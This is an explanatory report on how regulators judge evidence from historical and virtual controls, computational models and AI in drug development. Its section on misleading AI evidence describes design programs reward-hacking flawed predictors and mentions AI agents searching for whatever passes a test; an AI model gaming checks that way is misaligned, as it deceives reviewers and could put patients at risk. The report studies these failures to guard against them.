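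In advanced breast cancer, a less predictable disease, comparisons with earlier patients misled doctors. In the 1980s and 1990s, women who had very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant outlived earlier patients on ordinary chemotherapy. Rahman and colleagues (1997) looked back at 1,581 women who had received only ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have been fit enough for a transplant had lived for a median of 30 months, compared with 17 months for the others. Selecting healthier women could therefore have produced much of the apparent benefit. Tens of thousands of women had had the procedure by the time Stadtmauer and colleagues (2000) published a randomised trial. In that trial, 32% of women were alive three years after a transplant, compared with 38% on conventional treatment, a difference that could have been due to chance.

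FDA reviewers caught a similar problem in 2019. The maker of selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer myeloma, compared survival in its single-group trial with survival in clinic records. The reviewers rejected the comparison, partly because it could credit the drug with time that patients had to survive before they could receive it. FDA approved selinexor anyway, because the cancer had responded in about a quarter of patients. Myeloma rarely shrinks without treatment, so FDA could judge this result without a comparison group.

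FDA regulations reserve historical controls for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable death rates or drugs whose effect is obvious. In draft guidance from 2023, the agency warned that in many situations an external control is unlikely to provide credible evidence that a drug works. It said developers should choose another design in those situations, even if the disease is rare.

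### Borrowing part of a control group

A developer can also randomise some patients to a control group and supplement their data with data from past patients. Statisticians call this *borrowing* and often do it with Bayesian methods, like those FDA statisticians used for belimumab in children.

In a simple version, each past patient counts as a fraction of a current one. If a trial has 300 randomised controls and borrows 400 past patients at half weight, it has the equivalent of 500 controls. The past patients make up 200 of those 500, or 40%, so 40% of any difference between past and current patients ends up in the result. The next table assumes that past patients declined by 5 points more than the trial's own placebo patients would.

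| How the trial uses past patients | Average error in the drug's benefit |
|---|---|
| To train forecasts that serve as covariates | 0 points |
| At half weight, alongside 300 randomised controls | 2 points |
| As the whole control group | 5 points |

Some methods automatically give past patients less weight if they differ from the current controls. These methods work best when the trial has many current controls, because a real difference can be hard to distinguish from chance in a small group. But developers most want to borrow data from past patients when the control group is small.

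FDA became more open to these methods in January 2026. Its draft guidance, summarised in FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a drug's safety and effectiveness, and its examples include borrowing data from earlier trials. FDA expects the methods to be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where few patients are available. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* adds that developers must justify using the earlier data and show that doing so will not bias the results.

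Nobody can fully demonstrate that before the trial. Developers can simulate how often a useless drug would pass the trial if past patients differed from current ones by various amounts, and FDA can decide whether the risk is acceptable for that disease. The European statisticians told EFSPI that they are neither for nor against Bayesian methods but still worry about false positives in the trials that support approval. For trials in children, they want developers to explain why the trial needs outside data before discussing how to include that data.

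### Virtual control animals

Toxicologists are trying a similar approach with virtual control groups, which reuse the records of untreated animals from past studies. *Introducing the concept of virtual control groups into preclinical toxicology testing* (2020) describes such groups as already established in clinical trials, which overstates how readily regulators accept them in human trials. But the approach may be safer in rats, because laboratories breed them to be alike and keep them in nearly identical conditions.

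VICT3R, a project funded by the European Union and industry, collects the records. Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*, report that by December 2025 its database covered about 101,000 animals from 6,444 studies, two-thirds of them in rats. To check the method, companies replaced the control groups of finished studies and looked at whether the conclusions changed. EMA's *Draft Qualification opinion for Virtual Control Groups (VCG)* (2026) describes how they did this:

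1. Find past control animals of the same strain and sex, from the same supplier and laboratory, with the same housing, diet and length of dosing. They normally come from the previous five years.
2. Keep those whose starting weight fell within the range of the treated animals.
3. Draw a group the size of the original control group, and usually repeat the draw 100 times.
4. Rerun the original statistical tests, and have a toxicologist judge whether any changes matter.

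If too few past animals match a planned study, the laboratory has to use real controls.

The companies reanalysed eight rat studies for EMA using virtual controls, and in all eight they identified the same harmed organs and the same threshold dose as with the real controls. Some smaller findings changed. In one study, for example, the reanalysis did not detect a rise in white blood cells or a fall in blood sugar at the highest dose.

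Agreement in all eight studies is weaker evidence than it seems. EMA acknowledges that threshold doses depend mainly on deaths, severe symptoms and tissue damage, which swapping the control group does not affect. In three of the studies, even the highest dose had caused no adverse effects. The original study directors, who knew the original results, also helped decide whether the differences mattered. With only eight studies, the true rate of changed conclusions could be as high as 31%. Biocompare's *Virtual Control Groups Have Reached an Inflection Point in Drug Safety Testing* reports that Charles River, which runs animal studies for drug companies, found agreement in 20 out of 20 studies. The true rate could still be as high as 14%.

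*Analysis of rat toxicology studies* (Duchateau-Nguyen, Piraino and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder test on 40 Roche studies. It did not require animals from past studies to come from the same laboratory or supplier, and it compared liver enzymes directly instead of checking whether the overall conclusion held. Each study was given 100 virtual groups. In 46.9% of 657 comparisons, every virtual group gave a result within the original study's margin of error. In 2.6%, none did, and in the rest, only some did.

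In every case of complete disagreement, the real controls had unusual enzyme levels. Unusual controls can be useful because they may reveal that something other than the drug affected every animal in the study. In one of the 40 studies, the real female controls lost an average of 4 grams, while the virtual ones gained about 20. The treated animals had also grown poorly, so a toxicologist who saw only the virtual controls might have blamed the drug.

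Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A practical approach for regulatory acceptance of virtual control groups*, found a false alarm of this kind. In one 13-week study, treated male rats differed significantly in weight from virtual controls at 12 of 14 weighings, but from real controls at none. Across the two studies the researchers reanalysed, virtual controls reproduced the statistical significance of only 25% to 40% of blood and other laboratory measurements. The paper also reports "100% reproducibility" on a measure of biological relevance, but a change in the opposite direction counts as reproduced if it is within the normal range. The main toxicological conclusions were the same with virtual controls, though the researchers had picked two studies with clear effects.

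Matching works only for the conditions that laboratories record. *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups* describes how the anaesthetic procedure affects the levels of salts in rats' blood. If a laboratory changed its procedure two years ago, a five-year window would mix two kinds of control animal. Dammann and colleagues propose searching the records for sudden shifts and using only animals from after the latest one. Their method detects moderately large shifts reliably, but it needs enough data from after the change. *GanCtrl* uses generative AI instead of past animals, inferring from the treated animals in a study what untreated ones would have looked like. Its synthetic controls closely matched real ones in rats, but the program has to separate the drug's effect from the animals' normal state, which may be harder for a drug that acts in an unfamiliar way.

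EMA's draft allows virtual controls only in preliminary rat studies that help choose doses for the main toxicity study. This is a sensible place to start, because the main study still has real controls and can expose a mistake. The companies had also submitted 20 studies in mice, dogs, monkeys and minipigs, but EMA left those species out. The companies next want to replace some and then all of the controls in the main studies.

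Replacing only some of the controls has better support. When Duchateau-Nguyen and colleagues kept half the real controls, full agreement rose from 46.9% to 76.7%, and complete disagreement fell from 17 comparisons to one. Some of the improvement was inevitable, because half of each new group came from the original one. But the remaining real animals would have shown a toxicologist that something was wrong with the food or the handling. In a study with four equal groups, this design would save an eighth of the animals, instead of the quarter saved by replacing all the controls.

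## How do regulators decide whether to trust a model?

Regulators judge a model for one stated task, not in general. They want more evidence when a wrong answer could hurt someone and nothing else would catch the mistake. The FDA applies this approach to engineering simulations, drug-dose models and AI, and European regulators have adopted an international guideline based on it. None of the guidance sets a required level of accuracy, so developers and reviewers have to agree on a level for each case.

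### Question, risk and evidence

The developer starts with the question the model will help answer, such as what dose to give patients with kidney disease. The developer then defines the context of use, which covers what the model will calculate and what other evidence will count towards the answer. Next, the developer rates the risk of relying on the model, based on its *influence* (how much the decision depends on its output) and the *consequence* of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the more evidence the developer has to gather.

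The same model can therefore need very different amounts of evidence. If a developer uses a liver injury model to choose extra blood tests for a trial, the model has little influence, and a mistake may lead to only a few unnecessary tests. But if the developer uses it to skip an animal study, a mistake could injure volunteers.

The evidence is mainly of three kinds. Suppose a modeller assumes that the body removes a drug at a continuous rate of 10% an hour, and wants to know how much is left after ten hours.

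- *Verification* checks that the software solves its equations correctly. The exact answer is 36.8%. A simple program that moves forward in one-hour steps gets 34.9%, and one that uses six-minute steps gets 36.6%. The modeller can find this error without any data from patients.
- *Validation* compares the model with the real world. If patients clear the drug at only half the assumed rate, 61% will be left, and even a program that solves the equation perfectly will be wrong.
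- *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far off the prediction could be. If the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 12% an hour, the amount left could be anywhere from 30% to 45%.

### From metal implants to patients

Engineers worked out much of this approach for medical devices. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers known as V&V 40, calls for stronger evidence for a model when a decision relies on it more heavily or when a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

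FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) builds on the standard and advises device makers to follow nine steps. The developer defines the model's task, rates the risk, plans the evidence, carries out the plan and reports whether the results are good enough. The developer can discuss the plan with FDA before carrying it out. In a webinar of the same name, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) gave the example of a metal implant that might crack. A developer could ask whether the implant resists cracking under the worst load it is likely to face, since "Is the device safe?" is too broad a question.

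The developer also decides how rigorous each test should be. A laboratory test of the implant might use one sample, several samples, or enough for a proper statistical analysis. A developer whose model carries a high risk would be expected to choose the last.

V&V 40 assumes that modellers can check their predictions in controlled laboratory tests. They can bend metal until it breaks, but they can't test a patient that way. FDA's guidance therefore lists eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with animals, individual patients and whole populations. Pathmanathan stressed that the categories are not a ranking. But a group of virtual patients can match a whole population's average outcome even if many of the individuals are unrealistic.

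The device guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. It excludes models that rely only on statistics or machine learning, which include many QSAR models and digital twins.

### FDA's seven steps for AI

FDA's draft guidance for drug developers, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), adapts the approach for AI. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and the first example it lists is reducing the number of animal studies.

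FDA acknowledges that it took the main ideas from V&V 40, which engineers wrote for physics-based models. Those ideas don't carry over fully to AI, because an engineer can check a simulation against equations that also hold for the next implant, while a model trained on past patients usually has no such equations behind it. Nearly all the evidence for an AI model therefore has to come from how well it performs on data, so much of the draft is about where the data came from and whether they resemble the cases the model will be used on.

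FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary medicine, Drug A. This report adds the figures and results in steps 4 to 7 to show how the example might continue.

1. State the question. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The developer wants to know which participants are at low enough risk to go home.
2. Define the context of use. The model will predict each person's risk from laboratory results and other information collected before treatment. Nothing else will decide who goes home.
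3. Rate the risk. The model's influence is high because it decides alone. The consequence of an error is also high, because someone could have the reaction far from treatment. The overall risk is therefore high.
4. Plan the evidence. The developer describes the model and its training data, and sets a target that no more than 1 in 1,000 people sent home should have the reaction. It will test the model on a trial that played no part in building it.
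5. Carry out the plan. The model rates 600 people in that trial as low-risk, and none of them had the reaction.
6. Report the results, including their margin of error and any departures from the plan. By the rule of three, the true rate among low-risk people could still be as high as 1 in 200.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate. It made no dangerous mistakes in the test, but the developer has not shown that it meets the target. If 400 people went home in the new trial, two could plausibly have the reaction there.

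To meet the target, the developer would need about 3,000 low-risk people with no reactions, as many as a large Phase 3 trial enrols. FDA lists five options for a model that falls short. The developer can bring in other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, try another modelling approach, or abandon or revise the context of use. For Drug A, a safeguard might be having low-risk participants stay overnight in a hotel next to the hospital.

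Another option is for a doctor to review each prediction. The FDA would then want the developer to test the doctor and the model together. A doctor who nearly always accepts the software's advice adds little protection.

In FDA's second example, other evidence reduces the model's risk. The manufacturer of Drug B, an injection, uses AI to check from images that every vial contains the right amount of liquid. Underfilled vials could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence of a mistake is high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium.

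Developers who want to replace a study usually cannot reduce the risk in this way, because that study would have supplied the other evidence. They also can't lower the consequence rating by arguing that their model is accurate, since FDA wants them to rate the consequence without considering the model. A model that fully replaced an efficacy trial would have high influence and, for a serious disease, a high consequence of error.

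### Is the AI guidance final?

The AI guidance was still a draft on 20 October 2026, almost two years after FDA issued it. *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, FDA's list of drug guidance issued in 2026, contained no final version on that date.

Staff departures may be slowing the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left by July. Tala Fakhouri, listed in the draft as its contact in FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau it was "unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are" for AI across the agency. The drug centre does plan narrower guidance on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical trials, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

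FDA's newer web pages may also confuse readers looking for its AI policy, because federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. FDA (2026) describes SI as "formerly known as artificial intelligence or AI", so the term includes ordinary prediction models and does not mean a system more intelligent than people. The new name does not change what evidence a developer needs.

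In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development, which FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists among its resources. They include a clear context of use and performance tests that reflect the risk. The principles are a sign that the two agencies agree on the approach, but they are too general to determine whether a particular model is good enough.

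### The international guideline

ICH M15 covers all kinds of drug models, including PBPK models, mechanistic disease models and AI. EMA's medicines committee gave the guideline final approval on 23 January 2026 (*ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, 2026), and FDA issued its version in June (*M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, 2026). Companies can now use the same format to present a model to both agencies.

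Developers fill in a table with the question, the context of use, the model's influence, the consequence of a wrong decision and the overall risk. They rate the last three as low, medium or high and justify each rating. M15 adds a rating for *model impact*, or how far the plan departs from what regulators normally expect.

Merck's proposal to give pembrolizumab every six weeks predates M15, but it shows how the ratings might work. The model's influence and impact were both high, because Merck first submitted it in place of the usual trial. The consequence is harder to rate, because under M15 it depends on both severity and likelihood. A less effective cancer treatment could lead to more deaths, but patients' results at other doses made that outcome unlikely, so one reviewer could reasonably choose "medium" and another "high".

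At first, European regulators and the FDA reached different decisions on that proposal. A shared table would have made it easier to see where they disagreed, but it would not have helped determine which was right.

M15 also distinguishes validation from *applicability*, which is whether the model and its data are adequate for the particular use. For example, the FDA accepted the ibrutinib model for drug interactions but not for liver disease.

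The FDA recommends that developers write down their methods and criteria in advance. It encourages tests on independent data, which it says can be essential in some cases. Developers should also submit their data and code, or have them ready for reviewers, who can then rerun the analysis.

More specific advice is starting to appear. On 24 June 2026, FDA issued draft guidance on using mechanistic models to choose a first human dose based on the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect. Such a model could point to a safer first dose for a drug like TGN1412, but only if the people who built it knew which human cells the drug would activate.

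### The four principles for non-animal methods

FDA's March 2026 draft on new approach methodologies applies to cell tests, organ chips and computer models alike. FDA bases validation on four principles:

- The context of use should address a specific decision, such as how closely to monitor trial participants, what dose to give, or whether a particular animal species would provide useful information.
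- The method should have human biological relevance. A liver test, for example, should contain the relevant types of liver cell and be able to break down drugs as a human liver does.
- Technical characterisation should show that the method gives reliable, repeatable results. Developers report its sensitivity and specificity and explain what could make its results vary.
- The method should be fit for purpose, meaning that it helps FDA make a decision. If an established test exists, the developer should show that the new method characterises the risk at least as well.

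The technical checklist is mostly about laboratory work. Developers should describe where their cells came from, what liquid they grew them in, and whether the plastic in an organ chip absorbs the drug. Only about three of the checklist's nine items apply easily to software: the statistical methods, the predictive performance and the choice of reference chemicals. The checklist does not cover how to separate training data from test data, check code for errors or control software updates. The developer of a toxicity model would need to take guidance on these from the AI draft or M15.

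FDA also says that a method "does not necessarily need to be validated" for reviewers to consider it. An unvalidated test may be enough to address a specific concern about one drug when reviewers weigh it with everything else they know. Later in the draft, however, FDA calls validation "critical" to establishing that the data are reliable.

Drug companies found this confusing. In *Industry says FDA's guidance on animal testing alternatives needs work*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that many of the 118 comments FDA received on the draft asked for clearer expectations on validation. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, warned that the contradiction could discourage companies from using new methods, since few are fully validated. Genentech suggested a different word for the level of evidence sufficient for a regulatory decision. Amgen wanted FDA to distinguish between methods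 that explore a question, support other evidence, replace part of a study, or stand alone.

Amgen's suggestion would resolve most of the contradiction because it restates the idea of model influence. A cell test that helps explain a finding in rats can be useful before it is fully validated, but a method that replaces the rats needs much stronger support. Otsuka similarly proposed that FDA specify which methods need validation only if they replace a required animal study. FDA's draft already makes context of use its first principle, but it does not specify how the amount of validation should depend on that context.

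### Qualification

Validation normally supports a method's use in a particular developer's application, but if FDA qualifies a tool, any developer can rely on it for a stated context of use. FDA has separate routes for qualifying biomarkers, measures of how patients feel or function, and animal models. In 2020 it launched Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND) for tools that do not fit those routes, such as organ chips and some AI systems.

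A developer first sends a letter of intent, then a plan for testing the tool, and finally the full evidence. FDA aims to review these in three, six and ten months, so the reviews alone can take more than a year and a half. "Acceptance" into ISTAND refers to the first stage. When FDA accepted a letter of intent for Emulate's liver chip in September 2024, it agreed to work with the company on the proposal, but had not yet decided that drug developers could rely on the chip.

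Qualification saves the most effort when many companies have the same question. It suits fixed tools better than software that changes often. In its AI draft, FDA warns that a model's performance can drift when new data differ from the training data, and that after a significant change developers may have to retrain the model and test it again. A company that updates a qualified model could also have to test it again, because FDA qualified the model based on tests of the earlier version.

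FDA qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, in December 2025. It scores liver biopsies in trials of treatments for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists often disagree about the same biopsy, so more consistent scoring could make trial results more reliable. A pathologist still reviews each slide and decides whether to accept the score.

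AIM-NASH does not replace any animal study or human trial. Patients still take a drug or a placebo, and doctors biopsy their livers. EMA's qualification of PROCOVA likewise applies to trials that assign patients at random. Both tools are easier to trust than a model that replaces a trial, because each has a limited role in an experiment on real patients.

### What should a model be compared with?

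To validate a model, developers must compare its predictions with reference data. For toxicity, the data can come from animals or people, but either source can mislead developers about how well the model would do if it replaced animal tests.

Animal results are plentiful, but they often fail to predict effects in people. The next table applies the percentages that Monticello's team found in company records to 1,000 comparisons, assuming that 200 of them involve harm in people.

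| | Harm in people | No harm in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| No harm in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If a developer compared a model that predicted human harm perfectly with animal results, the model would appear to catch only 96 of the 224 harms found in animals, a sensitivity of 43%. A model that copied every animal result would score 100% but miss 104 of the 200 harms in people. Comparing models with animal results therefore favors models that reproduce the errors of animal tests.

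Regulators ultimately care about results in humans, but researchers have those results only for drugs that somebody judged safe enough to try in people. Suppose a group of drugs includes 100 that would be toxic to people. Animal tests catch 80, and developers drop them. The other 20 reach human trials and cause harm. A new model flags 16 of those 20, so its developer reports a sensitivity of 80%, the same as the animal tests.

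Nobody has human results for the 80 drugs that developers dropped. If the model would have flagged only 40 of them, its true sensitivity is 56%. Whether it makes human trials safer then depends on how developers use it.

| Tests before human trials | Toxic drugs that reach people |
|---|---|
| Animal tests alone | 20 |
| Animal tests and the model | 4 |
| The model alone | 44 |

The model is excellent as an addition to animal tests but dangerous as a replacement for them. The developer cannot see this in the human data, because a model that catches 80% of all toxic drugs would get the same score there. The human sample is also small, so a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity within that group of anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

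The same caution applies to the high score of Ewart's liver chips, which comes from tests on drugs that had already reached patients. The score is good evidence that the chips can detect dangers that animal tests miss, but much weaker evidence that they would detect the dangerous compounds that animal tests now screen out.

FDA has only partly dealt with this problem. In the March 2026 draft, FDA doesn't specify whether harm in animals or harm in people should count as the correct answer when developers compare a new method with an established one. If developers think the new method must agree with animal results, a method that predicts harm in people better than animals do could fail. In the AI draft, FDA recommends that developers describe the reference method behind their test data and summarise how well it performs. A developer who uses rat results should therefore also report how well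 rats predict the harm in people.

Developers can reduce the problem by combining references. They can use human results where these exist, and animal results for harms that arise the same way in animals and humans. They can also check the steps that lead to a harm, as CiPA's modellers did when they measured how drugs block human heart channels. Companies could run new models on compounds they abandoned after animal tests and share the results. If a model predicted that many of these compounds were safe, toxicologists could investigate whether the animal tests or the model was wrong, though they could not always tell.

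Researchers can more directly check a model that replaces human studies, because they can compare its predicted dose or benefit with a measured one. But this comparison still requires someone to run the human study, as ibrutinib's developer did for erythromycin and liver disease.

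## How can AI-generated evidence mislead?

AI-generated evidence usually misleads by looking more accurate than it will be on new drugs or patients. Often this happens because the model has learned patterns that hold only in the data its makers had. Sometimes it happens because a design program, a company or an AI agent has searched for whatever passes the test. The best safeguard is usually to check predictions against data that neither the model nor its makers have seen. For predictions about patients, those data usually come from human trials.

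### Good in one trial, near chance in the next

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested how well predictions carry over between trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. They used records of 1,513 patients from five randomised trials. Two trials enrolled adults with long-standing illness, and the other three enrolled adults in their first episode, older adults and teenagers. The models used up to 217 facts recorded at the start, such as symptoms and blood tests, to predict whether a patient's main symptoms would be mild or absent four weeks later.

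The researchers scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 50%.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The ones used to build the model | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Others from the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Those in a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Those in one trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

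If half of 100 patients were going to recover, a model with a score of 54% would classify about 54 of the 100 correctly, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. Researchers often test a model only on patients held back from the same trial. This shows whether the model has memorised its training patients, but not whether it relies on something peculiar to that trial, because the held-back patients share it.

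The trials also differed in how many patients recovered, from 24% of the older adults to 47% of those in their first episode. A forecast based on the first-episode trial could have been far too optimistic for older patients. If that forecast had replaced the older patients' placebo group, it could have made an effective drug look useless.

Researchers disagree about why the models failed. Chekroud's team suggests that patients differ too much between trials, that the trials did not record the right information, or that outcomes depend heavily on local circumstances. Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, attribute much of the failure to the number of predictors. They trained models on 33 predictors, then added more than 100 columns of random numbers as extra predictors. Balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53% for one type of model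 and from 58% to 54% for the type that Chekroud's team mainly used. They drew the training and test patients at random from the same pool of trials, so differences between trials could not explain the fall.

With 33 predictors and about three times as many patients, Hieronymus and colleagues' combined model reached 63%, and 68% on three trials that weren't used to train it. Chekroud's result was therefore partly avoidable. But Hieronymus and colleagues call their scores "far from being clinically useful", and acknowledge that the models may partly rely on the trivial fact that a patient who starts close to the cut-off for remission is more likely to cross it.

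*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) gives some support to that suspicion. Coutts, Mena and colleagues trained a model on each of two psychosis trials and tested it on the other. Predictions of remission held up in the other trial, with balanced accuracy of 64% and 66%. But even within a single trial, predictions of how much a patient would improve explained only about 2% to 5% of the variation between patients. Predicting who will end up with mild symptoms is easier than predicting who will get better, and a developer could present a model that does the first as if it did the second.

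The safeguard is to test the model on entire trials not used to build it, using the outcome that matters for the decision. Coutts and colleagues report that a review of prediction models in psychiatry found that most had never been tested on outside data.

### Test cases that resemble the training cases

*Data leakage* happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training. A researcher may put the same case in both the training and test sets, or use the whole dataset to fill in missing values before dividing it. A model can also use a measurement that doctors take only after they know the outcome.

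*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their update, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, raises the count to about 650 papers in 30 fields, most of them medical, and suggests the true number is much higher. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes the original 294 papers as "invalidated", but the 2023 survey says only that leakage affected them and in some cases led to wildly overoptimistic conclusions. The size of leakage's effect varies a lot, so a paper with leakage is not necessarily wrong.

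A drug-discovery program can score well on a test by recognising molecules it has already seen. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) examined a dataset that researchers use to compare programs for finding active molecules. It found 2,491 inactive molecules in both the training and validation sets and, for one target protein, 323 pairs of closely similar active molecules split between the two sets. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that an audit of 51 datasets found flaws that can change which algorithm appears to work best.

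Removing duplicates does not solve the problem, because near-copies remain. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) describes stricter ways to divide the molecules into training and test sets. A *scaffold split* puts molecules with the same core structure in the same set, so the model is tested only on new cores. A *time split* trains the model on older molecules and tests it on newer ones, as the test of DeepDILI did.

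Even a scaffold split can make a model look better than it is. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from molecules with unusual physical and chemical properties and few close neighbours in the dataset. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen harmful drug above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A model of liver injury scored 0.81 on a scaffold split and 0.58 on the unusual molecules. A more complex model fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, but the researchers completed only one run of it, so the better result may be luck.

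A model that predicted whether drugs reach the brain scored 0.88 on the most ordinary fifth of the test molecules but 0.41, worse than guessing, on the most unusual fifth. The share of molecules that reach the brain dropped from 65% in the ordinary group to 14% in the unusual group, while the model's average predicted probability rose from 71% to 91%. The model was most confident about the group it most often got wrong, so a toxicologist could not have relied on low confidence to flag its errors.

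The usual safeguard is to define an *applicability domain*, the range of chemicals for which the model's predictions are reliable, and to disregard predictions outside it. But chemists can measure similarity in several ways, and Zheng and colleagues found that these measures agree only weakly, so a drug can closely resemble the chemicals the model was trained on by one measure and be completely unlike them by another.

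### Errors copied from the training data

If the training data and the test data contain the same mistake, the model will score well by repeating it. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals: software beats animal testing* compared a program with repeat runs of six common animal tests. The program's balanced accuracy was 87%, and the repeat tests' was 81%. But the answers counted as correct also came from animal data. The program was better than a second animal test at predicting animal results, which is useful if a regulator would otherwise ask for that test. The comparison doesn't show that the program is better at predicting harm to people.

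A model trained on thousands of animal tests can average out random errors, such as a badly prepared sample, but not a difference between animals and people that affects every test. Fialuridine caused no liver injury in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys, so a model trained on flawless data from those species would probably have predicted that it was safe.

Some training data are predictions rather than measurements. Zheng and colleagues point to a database of 31,561 natural products from the sea, in which the toxicity and absorption values come from an older prediction program. A model trained on these values learns to imitate that program, so close agreement with the database does not show whether either is right.

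Data can also leave out some of the people who will take the drug. In its AI draft, FDA names unrepresentative data as a source of bias. Coutts and colleagues found that their models' accuracy varied with patients' sex, ethnicity and medication. They could not compare ethnic groups within one of the two trials, because about 96% of its patients were white.

Too much of the blood thinner warfarin causes bleeding, too little allows clots, and the right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. Kimmel and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,015 patients to a dosing formula that used genetic tests or to one that did not. The genetic formula left out several gene variants that are more common in people of African ancestry. The two formulas did equally well overall, but among Black patients the genetic formula kept the blood in the target range 35% of the time, compared with 44% for the simpler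 one. This difference was detectable because about a quarter of the participants were Black. Developers can check for the same problem by reporting accuracy separately for each group, and can limit the context of use to groups with enough data.

### Designing a drug to pass the test

A toxicity model can be accurate on ordinary molecules but much less accurate on molecules that a program has designed to score well on it. Design programs generate molecules, score them with predictive models, and then generate more like the ones that scored well. If a model wrongly gives better scores to molecules with some odd feature, the program will tend to produce molecules with that feature. Computer scientists call this *reward hacking*. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives the example of a program rewarded for molecules that appear to fit tightly into a protein. The program may add long, floppy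 chains, which improve the calculated fit but make the drug harder to manufacture and less able to enter cells.

In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), a program designed cancer drugs against the protein EGFR. Three models predicted how strongly each molecule would block EGFR, how long it would last in the body and how well it would cross membranes. Without a safeguard, the predicted scores rose while the molecules drifted far from anything in the training data and looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any molecule that was too unlike the training data of any of the three models. The program then produced molecules with the core structure of known EGFR drugs, including one that is already approved. However, the safeguard also steers the program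 away from the new kinds of molecules that make AI design attractive.

None of those models predicted toxicity, but selection could have the same effect on models that do. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are toxic, and a predictor flags 95% of the toxic ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. It clears 25 toxic molecules and 450 safe ones, so about 5% of the cleared molecules are toxic. The company then keeps only the most potent. If toxic molecules are often potent because they bind to many proteins, 40% of them might pass this step, compared with 2% of the safe ones. That leaves 10 toxic molecules and 9 safe ones, so more than half of the finalists are toxic even though the predictor is as accurate as before.

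According to *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, the risk that a score will mislead is fairly contained when the score only ranks finished molecules, and greater when the design program uses it as a target. One check is to score the finished molecules with a control model that was not used to design them, though laboratory tests are a better check. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which designed molecules scored well on the target model but poorly on control models, and it attributes the problem to the predictive models rather than the design programs.

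FDA's draft guidance on AI does not cover drug discovery, so a developer could follow it without mentioning that the predictor behind a safety claim also guided the drug's design. Reviewers should ask developers whether the same predictor was used for both.

Companies that share a predictor also share its errors. Suppose 20 companies each develop a drug that causes the same unusual kind of liver damage, and any predictor has a 10% chance of missing that kind of damage. On average, two drugs get through whether or not the companies share a predictor. If each company uses a separate predictor and the predictors' errors are independent, the chance that six or more drugs get through is about 1%. If they all use the same one, there is a 10% chance that all 20 drugs get through. Sharing also has an advantage, because correcting one model corrects every company's predictions. Qualification encourages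 companies to share tools, so a qualified predictor needs especially thorough testing.

### Choosing which result to submit

Drug companies have often published favourable human trials and left out the rest. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Turner's team could count the missing trials because companies had to tell the FDA about them before starting. But a simulation needs no volunteers or permission, so a company can run one and delete it without leaving a public record.

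If a drug is useless and each model has a 5% chance of showing a benefit, the chance that at least one of 20 independent models will show one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Models built on the same data tend to agree, which lowers this chance, but a company can run thousands of models.

Choosing the best-scoring model from many can also exaggerate its accuracy. Suppose a company builds 50 toxicity models that are each right 70% of the time and tests them all on the same 100 drugs. The best will score about 80% by luck alone. Choosing the best performer is normal practice, so this can happen without any dishonesty.

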